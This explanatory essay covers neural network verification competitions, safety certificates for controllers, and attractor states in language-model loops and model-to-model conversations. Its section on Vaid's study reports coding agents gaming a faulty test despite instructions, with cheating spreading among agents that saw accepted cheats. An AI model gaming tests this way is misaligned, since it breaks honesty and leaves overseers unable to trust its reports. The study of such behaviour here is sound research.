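NNV ranked first on CIFAR-100 under the strict rule, with 190 of 200 problems reported as verified. But α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of the problems NNV reported as verified also had counterexamples. Under the tolerance rule, NNV lost points for exactly 19 problems. Its developers had added a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

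In another benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in each of 50 problems, so that any approval would reveal a fault in the tool. CORA approved 18 problems and NeuralSAT approved 12. Under the strict rule, all 30 false approvals earned points. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may use known answers as the ground truth, and that tools should eventually have to produce proofs for their approvals. A small independent program could then check each proof, as Lean's kernel does.

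### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts their product in [−1, 1], but if q and k are always equal, the true range is [0, 1]. Softmax outputs also depend on each other because they must sum to 1, and simple bounds ignore this too.

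VNN-COMP 2025 included two small vision transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They had two and three layers and classified small colour images into ten classes with about 60 percent accuracy. The task was to prove that changing each colour value of each pixel by up to 1/255 would not alter the classification. α,β-CROWN proved this for 125 of 200 images within 100 seconds each and left the other 75 undecided. The proposers had removed images with known counterexamples and images that a simple method could verify. They had also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, with a simpler operation.

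Tools can verify larger transformers when fewer inputs vary. In another benchmark, they must determine whether a generated picture of a car shows it at the requested distance. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some are transformers. Three tools solved all 21 problems, but only five input numbers vary. A long prompt to a language model has thousands of tokens, each with tens of thousands of possible values, and the model has billions of parameters.

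Researchers have also tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network computes its answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. The most direct proof runs the model on every possible list, about 17 million for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the model's mechanism to cover many lists at once, but it usually gives a weaker bound.

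Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation accounted for, because a proof has to allow for the worst case of every error this noise could cause, and those errors add up. Accuracy also differs from the properties above, because a proof that a model is 95 percent accurate does not identify the 5 percent of lists on which it may fail. Such a proof would not protect against an adversary who chooses the list.

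### Feeding the output back into the input

The properties in VNN-COMP concern a single pass through a network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each action changes the state it receives next. *Closed-loop reachability* computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered, though not necessarily afterwards.

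Any looseness in the bounds computed at one step carries over to the next. Suppose a network outputs u = −x/2 and the next state is x + u, so the state halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], the network's output range is exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, although the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58 and the true range about ±0.001.

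The bounds on the network were exact here, so the error came from adding x and u as if they were independent. Tools reduce such errors by representing the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small error term, so that terms can cancel. They also divide the starting set into smaller boxes, which multiplies the computation.

A second yearly competition covers this kind of proof. In 2026 it tested four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). In the cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The tools must prove that for 5 seconds the gap stays above a safe distance of 10 metres plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

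The proof covers a small set of starting conditions: the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, the front car's speed is between 32 and 32.2 metres per second, and the rear car's is between 30 and 30.2. All four tools proved the property, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. Their proofs don't cover a rear car that starts at 29 metres per second, or anything that happens after the first five seconds.

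| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Cart with rotating weight, 3 tasks | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved | 3 proved |
| Unicycle-like vehicle | proved | proved | – | proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Single pendulum | proved | proved | refuted | proved |
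| Double pendulum, 2 controllers | 1 refuted, 1 undecided | 1 proved, 1 refuted | – | 1 proved, 1 refuted |
| Airplane | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Attitude control | proved | proved | conflicting reports | proved |
| Quadrotor | proved | proved | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |
| Navigation, 2 controllers | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved | 1 proved |
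| Cart and pole | proved for a smaller starting set | undecided | – | – |

A dash means that the tool has no listed result. The single pendulum results show that a verdict can depend on the world model. Three tools modelled the controller as updating at fixed intervals, as the benchmark specifies, and proved the property. immrax modelled it as reacting continuously and found a violation.

CORA took 33 seconds on the quadrotor, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each of six starting ranges by a factor of 100, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. In the cart-and-pole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 uses of the network. CORA's proof for this problem covers 40 percent of the starting range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6 percent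 of the volume.

No tool could verify the docking benchmark as stated. Simulated spacecraft behaved well, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which makes the permitted speed depend on the distance from the target. None of the controllers in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025.

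### Building systems that are easier to certify

Developers can also make the system easier to verify through training. The navigation benchmark tests this with two controllers for the same robot, which must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the training program passed whole sets of nearby states through the network and adjusted the weights to suit the entire set. The networks are the same size, but CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

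The certificate can be trained in a similar way. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a neural network as the barrier function B and verify it during training, instead of alternating between training and verification. At every step, their program computes guaranteed bounds on B over all starting states and all unsafe states. It also encloses every state where B = 0 in a collection of simple shapes and bounds B's rate of change on each. The training loss, which the program tries to reduce, is the sum of the amounts by which these bounds violate the barrier conditions. If the loss reaches zero, every condition holds everywhere and the network is already a certificate.

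Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested this method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables and found a certificate in all ten runs on each. On a linear system with eight variables, training took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80 percent of runs. But on a system with exponential dynamics, FOSSIL needed only 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. Success on that system also depended on the design of B. Training never succeeded without a hidden layer, and success rates for other designs and settings ranged from 0 to 90 percent. A loss of zero proves safety, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

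Much larger systems become manageable if they are monotone, like the gene network with 50 components. In a monotone system, a run that starts at or above another stays at or above it. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider monotone systems in which raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Traffic is an example if "unsafe" means that some stretch of road is too crowded. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate.

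This reduces the check on a whole box of states to its two extreme corners, a with the lowest values and b with the highest. The verifier confirms that if B(a) ≤ 0, then B is also at most zero at the state that follows b. If any state x in the box has B(x) ≤ 0, then B(a) ≤ 0 too, because B is monotone, so the check applies. The state after x is no higher than the state after b in any variable, so B is at most zero there as well, and using the simulator once is enough to check the infinitely many states in the box.

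Alavi and colleagues build B from networks with no negative weights to keep it monotone. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables, based on a model of a power grid, using 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes of computing. A traffic model with 1,000 variables took 151,001 queries and 9 minutes. One older method failed to finish either system in 12 hours, and another ran out of memory on both. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables if the number of boxes does not also grow.

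As with the gene network, monotonicity is an assumption that must be justified by physics or by the system's design. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may reach unsafe states that the original never would. If it does, the search finds no certificate. Language models are a poor fit for the direct method because texts have no natural order in which a higher text always leads to a higher continuation.

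## Attractors, and what makes one pathological

An agent that never touches the backups might still get stuck rewriting the same report every night. To rule this out, a developer needs an exact definition of being stuck and a way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

### Fixed points, cycles and basins

A *fixed point* is a state that the dynamics map to itself. The system from the barrier example, x' = x + 0.1(x − x³), has three, at −1, 0 and 1. A *cycle* is a finite list of states that the system visits repeatedly in the same order. The same system has a cycle of two states, √21 (about 4.58) and −√21, each of which maps to the other.

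A set of states is an *attractor* if trajectories that start in it stay in it, all trajectories that start close enough approach it, and no smaller part of the set has both properties. Here 1 is an attractor. A trajectory that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.077, then to 1.060, and keeps getting closer to 1. By symmetry, −1 is an attractor too. Papers on language models usually call an attracting cycle a *limit cycle*.

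The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states whose trajectories end there. Every trajectory that starts between 0 and √11 (about 3.32) ends at 1. One that starts at 4 jumps to −2 and ends at −1, so a basin can have separate pieces, some far from the attractor.

An invariant set need not attract anything. The fixed point at 0 is invariant, but if a system starts slightly above 0, its distance from 0 grows by about 10 percent per step. The cycle at ±4.58 repels nearby states even faster.

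A slow region is also easy to mistake for an attractor. Starting from 0.001, the system takes 49 steps to pass 0.1 and only then moves off towards 1. An observer who stopped after 30 steps, with the system still at about 0.017, would conclude that it had settled near 0. Most experiments on language models run for 15 to 50 steps.

A frequent output is not necessarily an attractor. A program that prints "yes" with probability 0.9 at every step, whatever it printed before, will produce long runs of "yes" and will probably return to "yes" after a forced "no". But printing "yes" doesn't make another "yes" more likely. If a system is caught in a loop, the output should become more likely once it has occurred.

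The direct test for an attractor is to push the system slightly away from it and see whether the system returns. This requires an undisturbed run for comparison and enough steps to rule out slow drift.

### Why "pathological" depends on the specification

Whether an attractor produced by the dynamics is pathological depends on the specification. In the barrier example, every x ≤ 0 was unsafe, so the attractor at −1 is pathological and the one at 1 is not. If the specification forbade positive numbers instead, the attractor at 1 would be the pathological one, even though the trajectories would be the same.

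Convergence is often what the developer wants. Suppose a model revises a proof until it finds nothing more to correct, then returns the same text every time. It has reached a fixed point, whether the proof is right or contains an error the model cannot detect. Kaplanski (2026) points out in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* that a model can hold on to a false claim very stably, and that measuring the stability won't reveal that the claim is false.

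The specification also has to apply to trajectories rather than single states, because writing a sentence twice is harmless and no single repetition turns a report into a failure. A usable specification therefore defines a pattern and a duration, for example that the agent never makes the same tool call 20 times in a row without receiving new information. A fixed limit also makes it possible to detect a violation from a finite log.

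### What counts as the state of a language model

These definitions assume that a state can recur. But during generation the state is the whole text so far, so a model repeating "yes no yes no" never returns to an earlier state. Farid points out that claims about loops in generated text are therefore claims about a *projection*, a summary that discards part of the state. The summary might be the last few tokens, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing what a passage is about.

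A projection can repeat while the underlying system is still changing. Two texts may both end in "yes no", one after a single repetition and the other after fifty, and the model may give them different probabilities for the next token. So seeing the projection repeat doesn't prove that it will keep repeating.

An exception occurs when the software passes only, say, the last 1,000 tokens to the model and always picks the most probable next token. Once a ten-token loop fills that window, the input is identical to what it was ten tokens earlier, so the loop lasts forever if the computation is deterministic. With random sampling, even this loop eventually breaks, because every token has a nonzero probability. For sampled text, "attractor" can therefore only mean a region that draws in nearby runs and holds them for a long time.

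The forward pass poses a different problem, because attractors describe long-run behaviour and the forward pass is short. Each layer also has its own weights, so the model doesn't apply one map repeatedly. Farid concludes that researchers have to use finite-time versions of these concepts there.

### Repetition and paraphrase

Repetition loops are the best-supported case. Farid studied them in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older open models, and found that a loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts, up to a limit. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely, so the loop reinforces itself rather than just occurring often. These models wrote coherent text only in a narrow band of temperatures between repetition and nonsense, and for some prompts there was no such band.

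Farid also tried to push GPT-2 out of its loops by raising the temperature when a loop began, by deleting the text back to where the loop started, and by adjusting the temperature continuously. All three methods removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid argues that the trap is in the text already written, while the controllers change only the randomness.

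A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a similar problem on school mathematics. Below its recommended temperature of 0.6, it reworked the same step until it ran out of tokens. This would fail any specification that requires an answer.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles by having eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time working only from the previous version. Odd-numbered versions came to resemble each other, and so did even-numbered ones. They scored this pattern as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so 1 means an exact match. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

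A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle of two. The evidence for alternation is that, when all pairs of versions are compared, neighbouring versions differ more than versions two rounds apart.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible, meaning that the text a model has just paraphrased is also a good paraphrase of the result. When they asked for a version that differed from both of the last two, the models cycled through three versions.

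They also disturbed the loop by editing 5 percent of the text after every round. Without edits the score was 0.77. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 0.73, random insertions and deletions to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. The edits themselves may account for some of this fall, since they make any two versions differ more. The cycle also persisted when the prompt or model changed from round to round.

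This is good evidence that the pattern is robust, though disturbing a loop in every round doesn't directly test whether it returns to the pattern after a single disturbance. A stricter test would be to start the loop from several paraphrases of one sentence and check whether they all reach the same pair.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) sorts agentic loops into three types. A *contractive* loop settles into one cluster of similar outputs, an *oscillatory* loop moves among several clusters, and an *exploratory* loop never settles. Tacheny ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 50 steps on each of two prompts, starting both from the same sentence about music.

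A prompt to make the sentence slightly more fluent produced a contractive loop, in which each version had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 to the previous one. A prompt to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea produced an exploratory loop, in which similarity between neighbouring versions mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6 and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. If the specification required the model to stay on the subject, the exploratory loop would be the one that failed, even though it has no attractor.

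Neither prompt produced oscillation, which seems to conflict with the two-step cycles that Wang and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be due to measurement. Wang and colleagues compared characters, while Tacheny compared embeddings. Two wordings of one idea have nearly the same embedding, so a cycle between them can look like a fixed point when embeddings are compared.

Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a run of similar outputs, which would also include a slow region. At one setting of the clustering program, the fluency loop stayed in one cluster until step 18 and in another from step 21 to the end. If the experiment had stopped at step 18, the wrong attractor would have been identified. Tacheny did not perturb either loop.

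### Models in conversation

The best-known example is what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on tests of the models. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

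In automated tests that gave Opus 4 a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one, the model entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions. Reaching it from different starting points suggests a wide basin, but Anthropic did not push conversations out of the state to see whether they came back.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the state. The attractor is therefore a property of the whole setup, including the rule that both copies must keep replying, not just the model's weights.

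Later models behave differently under almost the same conditions. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The conversations ended in the bliss pattern 32 percent of the time for Opus 4.1 and never for models from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 instead ended up exchanging single emoji in 57 and 66 percent of conversations. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience.

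With Mythos Preview, 55 percent of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. Whether this is pathological depends on the use. It does little harm in an experiment with no goal, but it would keep two agents from settling an invoice.

Conversations without a task may be especially prone to this. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, a study of texts passed along chains of models, found stronger attraction under open-ended instructions than under more constrained tasks. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an informal experiment, ran many models for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts and found that each model ended in roughly the same way whatever the prompt. In one case, two copies of a model kept sending each other the same two phrases about grades and gyms.

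*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) offers some evidence that similar endings are attractors rather than just frequent outputs reflecting each model's habitual style. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, pairing seven models with themselves and with each other, and represented each reply as an embedding. In the self-debates, different models' replies began in a shared region and moved apart over the turns. A fixed style would have separated them from the start. The endings were similar when Ko and Geiping repeated selected runs with three random seeds, and models still separated when they had no side to defend.

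Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is weaker. It is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the first model's own spread. They treat a value above 1 as evidence of separate regions, but the average squared distance between two sets already includes the spread of both, so the value cannot be below 1. Two sets that overlapped completely and had equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight models in this comparison (the seven plus Claude Opus) scored less than that. Replies on different topics also became more alike over the debate for only three of the eight models, and less alike for the other five.

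Pairing different models is a kind of perturbation. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own usual ending (0) towards its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, 0.27 on average, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Models also moved off the line between the two endings, by about 0.8 of the distance between them, so a mixed debate doesn't just end at a point between the two. The partner stayed throughout, so these results show how models respond to a constant perturbation. Replacing the partner with another copy of the original model halfway through would test whether the conversation returns to that model's usual ending.

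### Pushing a loop and watching it return

Kaplanski ran the most direct perturbation test, in 37 experiments that mostly used GPT-4o-mini. Each run fed the model its own output for 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted text at a chosen step, then checked whether the run ended in a different cluster of texts from a matching run without the insertion.

Disturbed runs have to be compared with undisturbed ones because undisturbed runs also diverge. In loops that append each output to a growing transcript, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time. Inserting 40 tokens raised the figure to roughly half, and it levelled off near 67 percent. The inserted text therefore added at most about 32 percentage points to the rate that chance produced. The high rate for undisturbed runs is also a reason not to equate these clusters with basins, since a program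 that groups similar texts sets their boundaries.

Being in a different cluster at the end is not the same as having left for good. For lasting escape, Kaplanski counted runs that left their original cluster when the text arrived and were still outside it at the last step. The result depended on how the loop updated its context:

- **Append with limited memory.** When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36 percent of runs escaped after an insertion of 400 tokens. The loop had usually dropped the inserted text before the final measurement.
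- **Append with full history.** When the loop kept everything, escape passed 50 percent at about 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 percent by 1,500.
- **Replace.** When each output replaced the whole context, nearly every run appeared to switch clusters. This was mostly an artefact, because the inserted text became the next state. When the model saw the text once but the loop did not store it, only 12 to 32 percent switched.

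The experiments also included loops that formatted the history as a dialogue. The self-conversations in Anthropic's tests have this form, while the paraphrasing loops replace their context at each step. A perturbation result from one kind of loop may therefore not apply to the other, even with the same model. The memory rule, which determines what the loop keeps in context, is part of the dynamics, so it belongs in the developer's world model.

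The text may return to its original cluster because the loop pulls it back or because the disturbance has dropped out of the loop's memory. When that memory is limited, losing the disturbance accounts for much of the apparent stability.

Kaplanski also found that, with full history, insertions of 2,000 tokens at first seemed less likely than insertions of 1,500 to leave a run in the specific cluster it had been pushed into. After another 50 steps, this dip had shrunk by 73 percent, and what remained was compatible with zero.

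### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a case that is clearly harmful but hard to classify. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

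Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

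Cheating spread and persisted, but that doesn't establish a basin of attraction. The planted cheater never stopped, so it's unknown whether cheating would have continued without it, and the share of cheating was still rising at the end.

A rough calculation shows what might have happened next. Suppose the rates of 44 and 2 percent are constant, neighbours cheat independently, and a quarter of them are planted honest agents. If c is the share of the other agents cheating now, the next share is

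c' = 0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.75c)⁶).

Starting from 11 percent, this gives 33 percent after three rounds, close to the observed 30. The share then levels off at about 39 percent, whatever the starting share, even zero. On these assumptions, widespread cheating would be an attractor whose basin includes every possible starting state.

Other results from Vaid count against those assumptions. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, though a constant rate of 2 percent would have produced about 60 cheats. Warnings from honest agents also greatly reduced cheating. In a separate experiment with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The response also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

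The tendency to cheat seems to have persisted through the context, as with repetition loops. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent.

The remedy depends on whether the cheating is an attractor, though a specification can forbid it either way. If agents are only reacting to cheats in the record, deleting those cheats should stop the spread. If cheating is an attractor for the group, it will spread again after the deletion, starting from the few agents who cheat unprompted. To help distinguish the two cases, experimenters could remove the planted cheater and its code after a few rounds, and start other networks with many cheaters.

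## How to prove that a system avoids an attractor

Experiments can show that a system returns to an attractor, but not that it will never reach one. A developer can prove that it never will in three ways, each of which requires knowing something different beforehand.

| Proof | What the developer must know first | What the proof rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence, by a Lyapunov function | The good state, and a function that falls on the way to it | Every other attractor in the region |
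| Contraction, by Banach's theorem | A region the system stays in, and a suitable measure of distance | Every attractor in the region except one, which may be good or bad |
| Enclosure, by a barrier certificate | The bad attractor, and an outer limit on its basin | That attractor only |

All three work on the map from the earlier examples, x' = x + 0.1(x − x³), which has a good attractor at 1 and a bad one at −1.

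### Proving convergence

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the state reaches the target. Suppose the dynamics and V are continuous and the system stays in a closed, bounded region. If V stayed above some positive level forever, it would fall by at least a fixed positive amount at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V tends to zero and the state tends to the target.

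For the map, take V(x) = (x − 1)². Some algebra gives

x' − 1 = (1 − 0.1x − 0.1x²)(x − 1),

so each step multiplies the distance from 1 by the first bracket. On [0.1, 1.2] this factor lies between 0.736 and 0.989, and the barrier proof already showed that the state never leaves the interval. Every trajectory that starts there therefore converges to 1.

The proof also gives an upper bound on how long convergence takes. The distance is at most 0.9 at the start, so after 407 steps it is at most 0.9 × 0.989⁴⁰⁷, just under 0.01. But 42 steps are enough, because the worst-case factor, 0.989, applies only near 0.1.

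*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) describes how to check that V falls everywhere by testing finitely many points. If the change in V varies by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within τ of a tested point, then V falls everywhere if it falls by more than Lτ at each tested point. On [0.1, 1.2], L = 0.21 is large enough. With points 0.01 apart, τ is 0.005, so V must fall by more than 0.00105. It does so at 100 of the 111 points. The other 11 lie between 0.95 and 1.05, where V is so small that it cannot fall by much, so that neighbourhood needs a separate argument.

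The choice of V also limits how much of the basin the proof can cover. Unless there is a separate proof that the state stays in the region, the standard method requires a region of the form V ≤ c, which here is an interval centred on 1. The state 3 is in the basin of 1, but the smallest such interval containing it runs from −1 to 3 and includes the bad attractor. With this V, the proof can therefore cover only intervals between 0 and 2, although the basin extends to about 3.32. Richards and colleagues train a neural network as V so that the certified set can take the shape of the basin. They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables.

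### Proving that only one attractor exists

A map is a *contraction* on a region if one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, for some fixed L below 1. By Banach's theorem, if the region is closed and the map keeps the state inside it, there is exactly one fixed point and every trajectory converges to it. A fixed point exists because each step is at most L times as long as the one before, so the trajectory's total length is finite and it must converge. There can't be two fixed points, because the map would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

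The slope of the example map is 1.1 − 0.3x², which is below 1 only when x is above about 0.577. On [0.6, 1.2] the map is a contraction with L = 0.992. Below 0.577, nearby states can move apart. For example, 0.1 and 0.2 move to 0.1099 and 0.2192, so the gap between them widens even though both are converging to 1. Contraction is a stronger condition than convergence because it requires every pair of states to approach each other, while convergence requires only that each state approach the target.

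Whether the map is a contraction depends on how we measure distance. If we use the ratio between two states instead of their difference, the map is a contraction on all of [0.1, 1.2]. For instance, the ratio between 0.2 and 0.1 is 2, and it falls to about 1.995 after one step. Finding a suitable distance measure can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function.

A developer can prove contraction without knowing where the attractor is, but the proof doesn't show that the attractor is good. The map is also a contraction on [−1.2, −0.6], where the only attractor is −1. The developer still has to run the system until it settles and compare the result with the specification.

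### Enclosing the bad basin

The basin of −1 contains every state between −3.32 and 0, as well as separate pieces such as the states around 4. A developer can use a simpler set that contains the whole basin, without knowing the basin's exact shape. Here, that set is all x ≤ 0 and all x ≥ 3.3, and the barrier proof shows that a system starting in [0.1, 1.2] never enters it. If the set missed part of the basin, the proof could succeed for a system that ends at −1, but a set that is larger than necessary may make the proof fail for a system that doesn't.

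Keeping the system out of a small neighbourhood of −1 would be enough if there were no disturbances, because any trajectory that converges to −1 has to enter that neighbourhood. With disturbances, the system has to stay out of the whole basin of −1, because once it has been pushed in, it will converge to −1 even if the disturbances then stop.

Enclosure works only for attractors that the developer has listed. The barrier proof for [0.1, 1.2] relied only on the map being increasing there and on where it sends the two endpoints. The same proof would hold for another increasing map that agrees at the endpoints but has a second attractor at 0.3. A convergence proof would fail for that map because V would stay at 0.49 at the state 0.3 instead of falling. A contraction proof would also fail because 0.3 and 1 would stay 0.7 apart.

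This is a serious limitation for language models, since few developers would have listed an endless exchange of spiral emoji as a failure before seeing one. But the other two proofs need a target state where the system should end up, and a general-purpose agent has none while it is working. The developer can instead choose "finished or stopped" as the target. If the software allows an agent 200 steps, the developer can use the number of steps left as a Lyapunov function to prove that the agent will stop, but not that it will complete its task.

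### Reaching the goal without breaking a rule

A trajectory can pass through a forbidden state before converging to a good one. If the specification also forbids states below 0.7, the example map's trajectory from x = 3 violates the specification because it moves to 0.6 before converging to 1.

Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, study the set of states from which a system converges to a target without ever breaking a constraint. They describe this set exactly with a function that adds up, over the whole future trajectory, the squared distance from the target times a penalty that is infinite in forbidden states. The sum is infinite if the trajectory enters a forbidden state or fails to converge, since without convergence the terms don't shrink to zero. The sum is finite for every starting state in the set, provided that trajectories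 near the target approach it exponentially fast.

This sum can rarely be computed for every state, so Serry and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it. The network is not yet a certificate because its approximation has errors. They certify a small ellipsoid around the target and work backwards to larger regions whose states lead into it, using verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. They describe earlier methods as either too cautious or limited to systems with few variables.

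A *reach-while-avoid* certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe set and that it eventually enters a goal set and stays there. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) constructs such certificates for teams of robots and platoons of vehicles, using Lyapunov functions for the goal and barrier functions for safety. A single function of every agent's state would have too many inputs, so each agent has its own pair of functions, whose conditions involve only a limited number of neighbours.

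One agent's Lyapunov function may rise because of its neighbours, as long as these effects die out across the team. Suppose two agents have Lyapunov functions V₁ and V₂, whose rates of change are at most −2V₁ + V₂ and V₁ − 2V₂. Then V₁ + V₂ changes at a rate of at most −(V₁ + V₂), so it decays exponentially and both agents reach their goals. If the coefficient of each neighbour's term were 3 instead of 1, the sum could grow and the proof would fail. Zhou and colleagues can also transfer controllers and certificates from a small team to a larger one with the same local structure.

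### Models that loop until they settle

An ordinary language model passes its input through each layer once. A *looped* model applies the same block of layers repeatedly to a hidden state z, updating it to z' = F(z; x), where x is the input. It can therefore use more computation on a hard problem without writing more text. Because F is the same in every loop, fixed-point theory applies to it directly.

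*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that looped models often settle, with each layer in the looped block reaching its own fixed state. Most evidence of this kind comes from measurement rather than proof. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged once its hidden state changes by less than 2 percent per loop for the rest of the observed run. A state that grew by 1 percent per loop would pass this test, but after 100 loops it would be 2.7 times its original size.

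*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) proves that its model converges to a single fixed point if αλ is below 1, where α controls how much of the previous state carries over to the next loop and λ is the largest factor by which the layers can stretch the distance between two states. This is Banach's theorem with L = αλ. Training doesn't guarantee this condition, and for some inputs the hidden state kept oscillating in a small region.

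Their remedy is to move only part of the way at each step. Under z' = −1.2z, the state jumps back and forth across zero in ever larger swings, but moving halfway gives z' = −0.1z, which converges. They prove that small enough steps produce convergence near any fixed point where the eigenvalues of the map's linear approximation have real parts below 1. The fixed points stay where they were, but some that used to repel nearby states now attract them, and these may include ones that represent wrong answers.

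In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) introduce Attractor Models, which guess an output and then refine it until it stops changing. Their convergence theorem assumes that the refining block is a contraction near the answer, and they acknowledge that a trained block might not be. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7 percent of tokens settled within the step limit. Only 12.4 percent did when the block received the initial guess only at the start instead of at every step. A contraction converges to the same point wherever it starts, so a block that received no information about the question after the start would give every question the same answer.

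Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also argue that training discourages instability, because the exact gradient becomes very large when the system is close to losing stability. But they trained their language models with an approximate gradient that leaves out the factor that makes the exact gradient large, so the argument doesn't directly apply to those models.

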